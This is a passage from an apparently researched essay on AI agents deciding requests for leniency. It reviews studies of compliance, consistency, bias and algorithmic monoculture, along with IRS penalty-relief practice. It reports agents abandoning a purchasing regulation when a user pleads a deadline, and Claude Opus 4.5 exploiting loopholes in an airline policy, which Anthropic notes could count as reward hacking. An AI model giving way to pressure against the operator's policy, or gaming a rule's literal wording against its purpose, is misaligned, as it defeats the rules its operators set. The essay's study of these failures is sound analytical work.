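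In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) provide evidence that the first two explanations are not enough on their own. They tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. An environmental regulation required the company to use certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. These suppliers charged at least $5,200 for goods that others sold for $2,800. When the instructions stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time.

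The researchers then weakened the instructions to state only that the regulation existed and that a small fine was possible but unlikely. When an employee also pleaded an urgent deadline, no model complied with the regulation more than 9% of the time. Compliance by GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from at least 84% without the plea to 9% with it. A single message was enough to make a model give way.

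The deadline does not explain every failure, since Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8% of the time under the weaker wording even when nobody pleaded. The researchers also told the models to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked. Qwen 3.5 Flash then complied every time despite the deadline, but the other eleven models complied in no more than 45% of cases. A written policy can help a great deal, though how much depends on its wording and on the model.

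Okamoto and colleagues also suspect helpfulness training, but developers' descriptions of how they trained the models did not predict which ones complied. Researchers would have to change one feature of the shop at a time to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No stated policy | Add a rule against discounts and send the model the same messages from customers | Discounts nearly stop, even after long bargaining |
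| Long conversation | Make the same request at the start and after 100 messages of harmless chat | The model agrees more often after the chat |
| Training to be helpful | Compare versions of one model from before and after this training | The later version gives way more often |

The harmless chat matters because 100 messages of bargaining add arguments as well as making the conversation longer. If the model gave in after the bargaining but not after the harmless chat, the arguments would be a better explanation than the full context window. More than one explanation may be correct. For example, training may make a model tend to please users, while a clear policy limits this tendency until the conversation becomes very long.

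### Customer-service agents with a written policy

Current models hold to a written policy much better than Claudius held to its goal. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 132 customer-service cases, each with a policy that determined the correct outcome. Another language model played the customers. Some became frustrated when the agent refused them, some doubted their own memory and some gave up early.

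The table shows how often selected models made the correct decision and how often they also completed every required step. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the completion rate compared with a customer who had no particular manner. For a single model, these changes have a margin of error of about six points.

| Model | Correct decision | All steps completed | Change with a frustrated customer | Change when the customer gives up early |
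|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 94.1% | −1.0 | −9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 88.9% | −5.3 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.3% | 87.7% | −3.3 | −10.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.4% | 85.8% | +0.3 | −7.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 97.4% | 83.6% | −0.8 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% | 82.7% | −3.0 | −12.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.8% | 74.5% | +6.8 | −3.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 82.2% | 22.7% | −8.8 | −4.3 |

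The customer's manner had little effect on the decision itself. Across the 14 models compared in detail, 8.3% of decisions were wrong with an ordinary customer, and between 7.7% and 11.5% were wrong with each of the other types of customer. This supports the idea that a stated policy protects a model against persuasion.

The simulated customers were fairly mild, however, and none forged board minutes. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones, so real customers may get more leniency from these agents than the table shows.

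Agents with similar overall scores can also differ in how easily they give in to persuasion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 models on a test in which simulated passengers contact an airline. In 13 of the tasks, the passenger keeps pressing for something the airline's policy forbids. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

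Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the airline test's 50 tasks, including some where the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Excluding these tasks raised the average share that a model got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Even a well-made test of this kind measures obedience to a policy rather than good judgement about leniency. The scoring guide in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a violation when an agent gives in to an emotional appeal and makes an unauthorised exception. An agent that refused all returns of torn shirts could get full marks. Such a score would be useful to a benefits agency only if the policy already authorised the exceptions the agency wanted.

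### An airline passenger with an unchangeable ticket

In another version of the airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to help a distressed passenger without making an exception. He wanted to move his flights by two days, but the policy did not allow changes to basic economy tickets like his. It did allow passengers with those tickets to upgrade to a better cabin, where flights could be changed. Opus 4.5 therefore proposed that he pay for an upgrade and then change the flights.

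The test counted this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but acknowledges that in other contexts, finding a clever way around a restriction could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule in a way its makers did not intend.

The answer depends on why the airline imposed the restriction. If it wanted passengers to pay extra for flexibility, the customer did pay, and the agent gave him good service. But the airline may have wanted passengers to make that choice when they booked. Suppose 100 passengers would each pay $60 more for a ticket they can change, bringing in $6,000. If they learn that they can upgrade later, they may all buy the cheaper ticket. If ten then need to change their flights, the airline earns only $600 from upgrades.

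The route is even more clearly an evasion if the passenger then moves back to the cheaper cabin and recovers the $60, because he would have changed an unchangeable ticket at no cost. The company's system card, a report on the model's behaviour that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a second loophole, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as different from changing a flight.

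In both cases, the model read the rule literally, as models did when they refused to take back the torn shirt. Here the literal reading helped the customer, because the rule's wording left a gap. According to the system card, the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy included its purpose, which was to prevent changes by any route. The model was apparently not trying to help the passenger by any means possible, and the airline could get the result it wanted by explaining why the rule existed.

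If the airline would be willing to tell every passenger about the route, the agent should offer it to anyone who asks to change a ticket. Otherwise, the agent is probably exploiting a mistake. The system card attributes the behaviour to apparent empathy for people in difficult circumstances, so a passenger who described his problem less movingly might have been told only that his ticket could not be changed.

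### Why pleading can make leniency unfair

Two people with the same hardship may get different decisions because one of them describes it better. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with a language model. Their most effective strategies were emotional appeals and personal stories, which shifted the model's position in about 40% of cases. The debates were about opinions, not money, but an agency that uses a model to judge hardship would receive many letters with such appeals and stories.

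Persistence can matter as much as eloquence. If an agent wrongly grants a request one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Some companies' policies also favor customers who persist. In five of the 132 customer-service cases, the correct action depended on whether the customer kept pushing.

The limits on an offer can favour customers who ask for more, too. In the complaints experiment of *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), the agent's instructions say that a fair solution need not satisfy unsupported demands, but they allow compensation up to the amount the customer claims. Two people with the same loss could therefore face different limits if one claimed more.

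When nobody can check applicants' stories, a dishonest applicant can choose the most effective story, while an honest one has to describe what happened. Suppose an AI agent grants every persuasive request, and that 60 of 100 applicants have suffered a real hardship while 40 have invented one. If half of the honest applicants and 90% of the dishonest ones are persuasive, the agent helps 30 honest and 36 dishonest applicants and turns away 30 people in real need.

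AI makes fabrication easier. The Journal's forged board papers appeared to be AI-generated, and a Fortune editor used Claude to write the fake hotel letter. Language models can also help honest people who write badly, such as the benefit recipient who answered her notice in two lines. But if everyone's letter becomes equally moving, an AI system can no longer use the quality of a letter to judge who needs help.

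### The case for hearing people out

Ignoring what people say would not make the process fair. The overpaid recipient, like the banks in the economic model, has private information, in her case about the telephone call. An agent that never hears about the call will treat her like someone who noticed the mistake and kept quiet.

Listening to people also matters apart from the information it provides. Someone who must repay $1,800 has reason to want to answer the case against her, even if her answer changes nothing. Tasioulas made a related point about trials, in which citizen and judge respond to each other's arguments. A person who loses without a hearing also has less reason to accept the result.

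This is a strong argument for letting people speak, but the agent can do that without rewarding a moving speech. When the recipient mentions her telephone call, the agent can look for it in the contact log. If the call is there, it should count however well or badly she described it. An agency can test whether the writing itself affects the agent's decisions by submitting the same facts in a plain letter and an eloquent one and comparing the results.

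Agents also do worse with customers who give up early. In the cases that Deng and colleagues studied, some policies required the agent to refer a refused customer to a manager. The agents completed these cases 71.6% of the time with an ordinary customer, but only 47.7% of the time with one who said "never mind" after the refusal and left before the agent had arranged the referral.

Customers who doubted their own memory wanted the agent to check a fact against the record, but it often accepted their correction and moved on. Agents met this need in 85.7% of cases when the policy already required the check and in 25.7% when it did not. A required step can therefore protect hesitant people as well as restrain persuasive ones.

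Some hardships leave no record to check. A woman who fled a violent partner may have no police report and no papers, so an agency that insists on proof will refuse her along with people who invented the same story. Even if the agency hears her out, it cannot know for certain whether she is honest, so it has to decide how many false claims it will accept to avoid turning her away.

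## One model deciding every case

An agency that replaces hundreds of officials with one AI system may seem to have removed the problem that led Congress to create sentencing guidelines. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Courts and agencies need guidelines because their deciders differ.
2. Copies of one model do not differ.
3. An agency that uses one model therefore needs no guidelines.

### Other reasons for guidelines

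Decision-makers can differ widely. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases in Harris County, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. If one magistrate had heard every case, agreement would presumably have been closer to 76%.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if such differences are the sole reason for having guidelines. Guidelines also let people know in advance what to expect, and they record a choice about severity that a legislature can defend or change. If one Harris County magistrate heard every case with a young defendant, the magistrates would no longer disagree over such cases, but the county would also have a policy on young defendants that nobody had chosen. An agency that gives every case to one model likewise ends disagreement but ends up with a policy nobody chose.

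### Running the same file twice

The claim that copies of one model do not differ is roughly right for short, simple cases. The models that Katz and Zamir tested showed far less noise (unwanted variation between decisions on the same case) than people did. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* describes a similar result for choices about risk and trade-offs. When given the same scenario repeatedly, models gave nearly the same answer each time, while people's answers varied widely.

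Longer tasks leave more room for variation. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports a test in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed each legal task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make their output as consistent as possible. They were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions, but the best model reached only 57% on complex tasks. Two answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion matched, so the conclusions alone may have been more consistent. A waiver decision probably falls between the two, because it ends in a simple choice but requires analysing a file.

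An agency can reduce this randomness by running each file several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose a model would waive a particular debt in 80% of runs. Two people with identical files would then get different decisions 32% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs for each person would reduce that to about 11%.

However, voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If a debtor deserves a waiver but the model grants it in only 20% of runs, voting cuts her chance to about 6%.

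### Small differences between files

People with the same hardship submit different files, so an agency also needs to know how a model responds to differences that should not matter. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Even with randomness minimised, the change altered the model's output in more than 15% of cases on average.

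This figure includes small changes in a sentence, some of which may have been random. But 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting showed more biases than chance would explain. High consistency is poor evidence of fairness, since the researchers detected more biases in models whose output varied less, probably because randomness hides biases.

Most of the models in this test were small or medium-sized, and their sentences differed from the courts' by an average of 65 months. The later models in JusticeAxis came much closer to real sentences, so they may also be less sensitive to irrelevant details. But the researchers did not find that newer models in their own sample were fairer.

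The wording of the question can also affect a model's decision. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no"; another said "no or yes"; a third asked whether he was *not* covered. Such changes sometimes reversed the decision. All the models were open-weight except GPT-4, which is now very old, so the best current models may be steadier.

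An agency can put its question to the model in the same words for every applicant, but it can't standardize the applicants' letters. The Nanyang summary reports that models reacted more strongly than people to small changes in a scenario. A model can therefore be very consistent in a laboratory test that resubmits one file and still treat similar people differently, because real applicants describe the same hardship in different words.

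### Different models and new versions

Much larger differences can appear when an agency changes its model. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five models on whether to break a contract. In each case, a business had promised to do something for a customer, then received an offer so profitable that it could break the contract, compensate the customer in full and still make more money. Some legal theorists see nothing wrong with this because they regard a contract as a choice between performing and paying. Others think a promise binds even when breaking it would be profitable.

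GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Rizner's summary, *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, puts Gemini Pro in between, at 71.3%. All the models correctly calculated that breaking the contract would become profitable at about $2,001, so their advice probably differed because of values rather than arithmetic. A company that relied on GPT-5 would break every such contract and one that relied on Claude Opus 4.1 would keep nearly all of them, yet each would find its adviser very consistent.

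The researchers also told the models to act as the client's attorney. This made Claude Opus 4.1 24.4 percentage points more likely to recommend a breach and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less likely. An instruction that an agency has tested on one model may therefore have the opposite effect on the model that replaces it.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) also found differences in sentencing. Five models sentenced either a receptionist or a doctor for stealing from patients, and set compensation in a job discrimination case against either an ordinary company or a prestigious one. The table gives averages over ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer in the theft case.

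| Model | Receptionist | Doctor | Ordinary company | Prestigious company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years | $12.5 million | $24.8 million |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years | $13.9 million | $21.8 million |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years | $11.9 million | $25.1 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | $8.5 million | $17.2 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years | $24.3 million | $74.5 million |

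The receptionist's average sentence is 22 months longer with Gemini than with DeepSeek, while the doctor's varies by only about six months across the four models. With ten runs each, chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Single runs could differ much more than the averages. In the discrimination case, Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

On other questions, models agree with one another more than people do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found this when models filled in missing contract terms, even across different model families, settings and prompts. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

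A possible explanation is that many questions about reasonable amounts have a customary answer that appears often in training text. The contract study instead made models choose between profit and keeping a promise, and developers may have trained their models differently on that choice. Hardship waivers could raise either kind of question, so an agency cannot assume that another supplier's model would decide its cases the same way.

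A new version of the same model can also behave differently. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares two versions of ten models on choosing which of two job applicants to interview. One is the base version, trained only to predict text, and the other is the version its developer trained further to be useful. The further training made the models better at choosing applicants by their skills, but also 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models.

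The study compares stages of training, not successive releases, but developers also train models further between releases. If an agency's supplier updates its model in June, people who apply in May and July may get different decisions on the same facts. Because one model decides every case, the update would apply to the whole country at once.

### The same mistake in every case

If an agency solves all these problems and its model treats everyone with the same hardship alike, any mistake in the model's approach affects every case of that kind.

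Two hypothetical systems each receive waiver applications from the same 10,000 people, all of whom deserve one. In the first, 100 judges each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent. In the second, a single model also refuses 10%, but always the same people, perhaps because it misreads the records of anyone paid in cash. Everyone who is refused applies again, and in the first system a different judge hears each new application. The table shows how many people still have no waiver.

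| After | 100 judges | One model |
|---|---|---|
| First application | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second application | 100 | 1,000 |
| Third application | 10 | 1,000 |

Both systems get 10% of first applications wrong. But a second application succeeds for 900 of the 1,000 people the judges wrongly refused, and for none of those the model refused.

Real judges' mistakes are not independent, because judges have similar training and may share prejudices. If half of each judge's wrongful refusals concerned people whom every judge would refuse, a second application would succeed for about 474 of the 1,000. That is fewer than the 900 who would succeed if judges' mistakes were independent, but one model deciding every case would refuse all 1,000 again.

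Second chances also help people who should not receive a waiver. If each judge wrongly approves 10% of undeserving applicants, an undeserving applicant who applies to three independent judges has a 27% chance of success, while a single model with the same error rate would approve the same 10% however often they applied. Independent judges are therefore most valuable when a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful waiver, as it may for someone about to lose her home.

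A single model's mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it, since one change can fix all 1,000 cases. But finding it may take longer. When one judge refuses a cash worker and another approves her neighbour, the difference gives them reason to complain. If the model refuses them both, neither can point to a successful case.

### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or similar ones, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field has the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. When several employers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any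 one of them used before. Employers who share a ranking repeat its mistakes and lose the additional information that separate methods would bring to the choice of candidates.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated rejection of the same people in about four million real job applications. Algorithms built by one company, pymetrics, screened all the applications using applicants' results in online games. On average, the algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications. If each had rejected people independently at that rate, only about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten jobs would have been rejected from all ten. In fact, 4% were. The researchers' own comparison, which allows for different rejection rates at different jobs, also showed more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

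Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the jobs. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent employers fictional CVs, and repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each employer had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the CVs to be equally attractive, so employers had few real differences in merit to agree on. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the pymetrics pattern came from shared mistakes.

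Bommasani and colleagues also simulated people applying more widely. Every applicant in their sample would have passed at least 11% of the algorithms. But people would have had to apply for 25 jobs to reduce the share who failed everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Using models from different companies may not help much. In the study by Bone and colleagues, each of the ten models came from a different developer, but the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after the further training. Much of this agreement probably reflected applicants' qualifications, but the share also varied by demographic group, from 12.2% to 21.7%, mainly because of the bias against older people.

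*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agreed when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. If five models each wrongly refused 10% of deserving applicants, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would refuse fewer than 1% of those applicants. Shared errors would make both the vote and an appeal from one model to another less useful.

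Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger of exclusion is exaggerated, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm may change who those ten are, but not how many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

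This defence is weaker for leniency because an agency that waives one person's debt usually doesn't have to refuse someone else, unless it has a fixed budget for waivers. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when each algorithm approves everyone above a fixed score, more people succeed under several algorithms than under one. They also accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people where nothing limits how many times one person can win, as with film awards. They leave criminal justice to future research.

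Sharing one model matters more when a person could otherwise approach several deciders. Someone with a single benefit debt deals with one agency, so a shared model mainly affects her chances on appeal. But someone who asks a bank, a landlord and an electricity company for more time to pay would normally have three separate chances. If all three use the same model, a single mistake about her case could lead them all to refuse.

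Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more convincing: a shared system may stop learning. Suppose an agency forgives the debts of four people with gambling problems, and three soon build up new debts. A system that learns from these results might refuse all later applicants like them, and the agency would never discover whether the first four cases were unlucky. If ten offices each learned only from their own cases, some would probably keep granting such waivers and find out. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this result for a simplified model in which deciders always choose whatever has worked best so far.

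A single system could also experiment by granting some requests it would normally refuse. Online platforms already experiment when they show users results that may not be the best. A public agency that did this would have to explain to the people it refused why others with the same facts had received a waiver.

### Consistency without a correct answer

Many requests for leniency have no provably correct answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 experienced officials would waive a certain debt and 40 would not, all for sensible reasons. If 100 people with such debts each see a different official, 60 receive a waiver. A consistent model gives a waiver to all 100 or to none. Either way, the outcome no longer depends on which official a person happens to see, and anyone who learns the model's answer can plan around it. But the agency has become much more generous or much stricter, perhaps without intending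 to.

The choice between those results may also favour some groups. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers generally fell within the range of human answers, but tended to favour the government and companies more than people's answers did. They were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The researchers regard these patterns as preliminary. If they hold for waivers, a consistent model would decide every case using a view of fairness that suits creditors better than debtors.

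The models sometimes gave almost the same figure every time they were asked a question on which people's answers varied, in effect turning a standard into a rule. *Generative Gap Filling* uses another researcher's data to calculate that three models' answers differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical person's differed by 21 to 23. By that measure, using one of these models for every case would be rather like letting one ordinary person decide them all, so the consistency of a model's answers should not be mistaken for the public's view.

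According to Bar-Ilan University, Ori Katz proposes testing five qualities in such cases: consistency, accuracy, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly consistent but has no sensitivity to the facts of a case.

### What disagreement can reveal

When experienced people disagree about a case, the policy may be unclear. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from Thailand's bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers. All 29 broadly agreed where the marking rules specified how to award the marks. But where the rules left markers to judge the quality of the legal interpretation, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and the researchers considered both readings coherent.

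Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none, including the more capable ones, reproduced the minority reading. An examination board that used only models would have seen near-agreement and might have concluded that its rules were clear. A split with one examiner on the minority side could reflect a personal quirk, but it would have given the board a reason to look at the gap in its rules.

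Disagreement over waivers could be useful in the same way. If the policy does not mention mistakes by agency staff, officials may disagree about whether to forgive someone whom the staff misinformed. They may also disagree because one official has found a document that the others overlooked.

An agency can check the model against officials' judgment without making people's outcomes depend on which official they get. It could send ten officials copies of the same few hundred files, as in the 1974 sentencing experiment, and compare their answers with the model's. If nine officials would waive a debt that the model refuses to waive, the model probably needs correcting. If the officials split evenly, the policy leaves the question open, and whoever is responsible for the policy should answer it.

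## Guidelines that allow reasoned departures

Once an agency knows where experienced officials agree, it can write their answers down as a guideline. Some cases won't fit the guideline, so the agency must also decide who may depart from it, on what grounds and how often. The table lists five ways to limit departures, and an agency can combine them.

| Design | How it works for an overpaid benefit | What it should prevent |
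|---|---|---|
| Presumptive outcome with written reasons | The decider applies the guideline's outcome unless it records why this case is different | Departures that nobody can check |
| Closed list of grounds | The decider may depart only for a listed reason, such as serious illness | Improper or invented grounds |
| Decided cases as precedents | The decider finds the most similar earlier cases and follows them | Different answers to similar cases |
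| Limit on total leniency | A person, or the whole agency, can have only so many waivers in a given period | Steady growth in leniency, and repeated requests |
| Referral to a person | The system decides clear cases and sends the others to an official | Automated mistakes in unusual cases |

### How each limit can fail

Federal judges give reasons when they sentence outside the advisory range. Writing reasons restrains officials partly because it takes effort. Someone who needs 20 minutes to justify a waiver will do it for a strong case but may not bother for a doubtful one. After a few hundred files, however, an official may have a stock paragraph, such as "recovery would be unfair in all the circumstances", that they can paste into any file without explaining the decision.

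A language model can write a fluent page supporting either decision within seconds, so the effort of writing reasons no longer discourages departures. The agency can make the requirement to give reasons more useful by asking for one checkable fact, where it appears in the file, and why the guideline doesn't already allow for it. Staff can then delete that fact from a copy of the file and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, the stated reason probably did not produce it, unless another fact in the file was enough on its own.

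When a guideline requires reasons only for departures, a decider who follows it in a case that deserved an exception leaves no reasons for a reviewer to check. To find such cases, the agency would also have to ask for reasons in a random sample of ordinary refusals.

A closed list of grounds is easy to publish and check, but it excludes anyone whose hardship its drafters did not think of. It also gives officials a reason to misdescribe cases. If the list includes illness but not bad advice from the agency's staff, a sympathetic official might record the woman on $30,400 as having been ill. She would get her waiver, but the agency would have a false record of illness and no record that its list left out her situation.

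Precedents can fill these gaps as cases arrive, but a single case supports more than one rule. Suppose an official waives the woman's debt because staff told her that the payments were correct. The next applicant received the same assurance but had hidden a new job. He should get a waiver if the earlier decision means that anyone may rely on what staff tell them, but not if it means that only people who report honestly may do so. Both readings fit the woman's case, so someone has to choose between them by considering the policy's purpose. Language models also may not use precedents at all, since supplying them made little difference in Katz and Zamir's experiments.

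A limit on total leniency can make the result depend on when someone applies. If an agency allows 100 waivers a month and a flood leaves 160 people with good grounds, it must refuse 60 of them, although all 160 could have succeeded if they had applied over two months. Leniency can also shift to another form, as it did in the AI-run shop, where refunds tripled when the supervisor cut discounts. The limit does less harm if exceeding it only prompts an investigation. When waivers pass 100 in a month, someone looks into the cause, but the agency still grants waivers to people with good grounds.

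Referral depends on the system recognising which cases are hard. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 debts are exceptional, and that a model refers 500 debts to officials, including 210 of the exceptional ones. No official sees the other 90. If the agency sets the model to refer cases more readily, the model might refer 2,000 debts, including 285 of the exceptional ones. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take officials about 667 hours instead of 167. About one in seven referred cases would be exceptional, compared with about two in five before, so officials may get used to confirming whatever the guideline recommends.

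The missed cases are also hard to find afterwards. There are 90 of them among the 9,500 debts that the model did not refer, so a random check of 200 of those files would find about two.

### Relief from US tax penalties

The US tax system has combined several of these designs for years. The IRS charges penalties for filing or paying late, and in fiscal year 2009 it charged 12.2 million taxpayers at least one. Congress requires the agency to cancel a penalty when the taxpayer had "reasonable cause", a standard that covers people who took ordinary care but could not comply, for example because of a serious illness or a fire.

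Congress's auditors examined how IRS staff applied such standards before they had software to guide them. GAO's *IRS Generally Does a Good Job When Abating Civil Penalties* (1984) estimated that staff in six districts had been right to cancel 92% of the penalties they cancelled in 1981. But 26% of the decisions were wrong when taxpayers claimed reasonable cause for paying too little or failing to file required information. The sample contained only requests that the IRS had granted, so every error it found was too lenient, and the auditors could not tell how many people the IRS had wrongly refused. GAO also found that staff had little training in making these decisions and often lacked documents to support them.

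The IRS later began using a program called the Reasonable Cause Assistant. An employee reads the taxpayer's request, enters the relevant facts on a series of screens, and receives a recommendation. The IRS introduced an enhanced version in 2001 and required staff to use it because earlier reviews had found that they decided inconsistently when they relied on their own discretion. Employees could override a recommendation that did not suit the taxpayer's circumstances.

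In 2010 the IRS's usability laboratory watched employees work through test scenarios with the program. The employees got 31 of 56 wrong, though most believed they had handled the cases correctly. The Taxpayer Advocate Service told Congress in its 2010 annual report that the program was producing wrong decisions more than half the time and replacing human judgement instead of supporting it.

The IRS replied that the test measured whether employees chose the right screens and entered the right information, not whether the final decision was correct. In real work, an employee could also abandon a result that seemed wrong. The reply is partly fair, since a wrong entry can still lead to the right answer. The test used only 56 scenarios, so the 45% has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points. The GAO figures come from real decisions of a different kind, so comparing them with the test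 result cannot show whether the program made decisions worse.

Even so, a program that receives the wrong facts cannot reliably give the right answer. The test suggests that the hard part was reading a letter and deciding what kind of excuse it contained. Employees had to do this themselves, and the IRS had trained them mainly to operate the software's screens.

Employees overrode the program in 1% of cases in 2005 and 2% in 2009. Until September 2010, they needed a manager's approval to do so. The low rates could mean that the recommendations were usually right, or that employees didn't notice when they had picked the wrong category. An employee who believes the category is right has no reason to override the result, so overrides do little to correct a wrong description of the case.

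Outside auditors have reported less about the program's accuracy. *Penalty Abatement Procedures Should Be Applied Consistently to All Taxpayers* (2012), by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS, found that the agency did not always process relief requests accurately but had corrected the problem at once. Its summary gives no figure for the errors. The IRS later told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that it was revising the program's categories after holding focus groups at tax conferences in 2024.

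### First-time relief

The rule for first-time relief grew out of a case that reasonable cause did not cover. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Systemic First Time Abatement Policy Currently Under Consideration by the IRS* describes a taxpayer who posted his return on time with a cheque for $200,000, but put $1.40 of stamps on an envelope that needed $1.50. The post office returned it, he sent it again a day after getting it back, and the IRS charged him $10,000 for filing late, plus a penalty for paying late. Because his mistake was careless, he could hardly claim the ordinary care that reasonable cause requires.

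The Advocate asked Congress for a "one-time-stupid-act" exemption. The IRS then itself adopted a similar rule that cancels the penalty for anyone with a clean record over the previous three years, whatever the excuse. By fiscal 2009, this rule accounted for 82% of the penalties that staff cancelled through the software, so staff had to judge an excuse for only the other 18%.

People had to ask for first-time relief, however, and most did not. TIGTA estimated that for tax year 2010 about 250,000 late filers and 1.2 million late payers qualified for relief but did not receive it. They paid more than $181 million in total, about $125 each. The pattern was similar in fiscal 2025, when nearly 220,000 taxpayers received the relief on request. The National Taxpayer Advocate estimates that automatic relief would have reached over 1.5 million.

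The IRS is making first-time relief automatic, starting with 2025 annual returns and 2026 quarterly ones. Automatic relief fully replaces the old procedure for eligible returns due from 1 January 2027. Until then, some people who qualify may still get a penalty notice and have to ask for relief.

The three-year condition limits total leniency, but it can hurt people who are given first-time relief when they had a good excuse. Suppose a woman files late in the first year because she is in hospital, and the IRS automatically waives the penalty under first-time relief. In the third year she forgets to file on time, and she must pay the penalty because she has already used that relief. If the IRS had excused the first year for reasonable cause, she would still have had first-time relief for the third.

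According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, IRS leaders had agreed in writing to preserve reasonable-cause relief but changed their minds because considering it would take more resources. A computer cannot identify reasonable cause from a record of on-time returns alone, since the record doesn't show a hospital stay. The Taxpayer Advocate Service proposed letting someone in the woman's position prove in the third year that she had reasonable cause in the first, so that the IRS would not have to investigate every excuse in advance. Only people who needed relief a second time would have to produce evidence, though some would have lost their papers by then.

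### The English rule against fettering discretion

In English law, when Parliament gives a public authority discretion, the authority may adopt a policy for using it but must not "fetter" the discretion by treating the policy as binding in every case. A public authority therefore often cannot let its software apply a guideline to everyone without allowing departures.

The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology*, decided by the House of Lords in 1970. A ministry gave firms grants towards equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges accepted that a ministry facing many similar applications could have a policy precise enough to call a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry had listened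 to British Oxygen, so it was entitled to refuse the grants.

In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade*, Lord Reid said that an authority must not "shut his ears to an application", according to a summary of the case. The authority must therefore consider making an exception, but it may still refuse after proper consideration.

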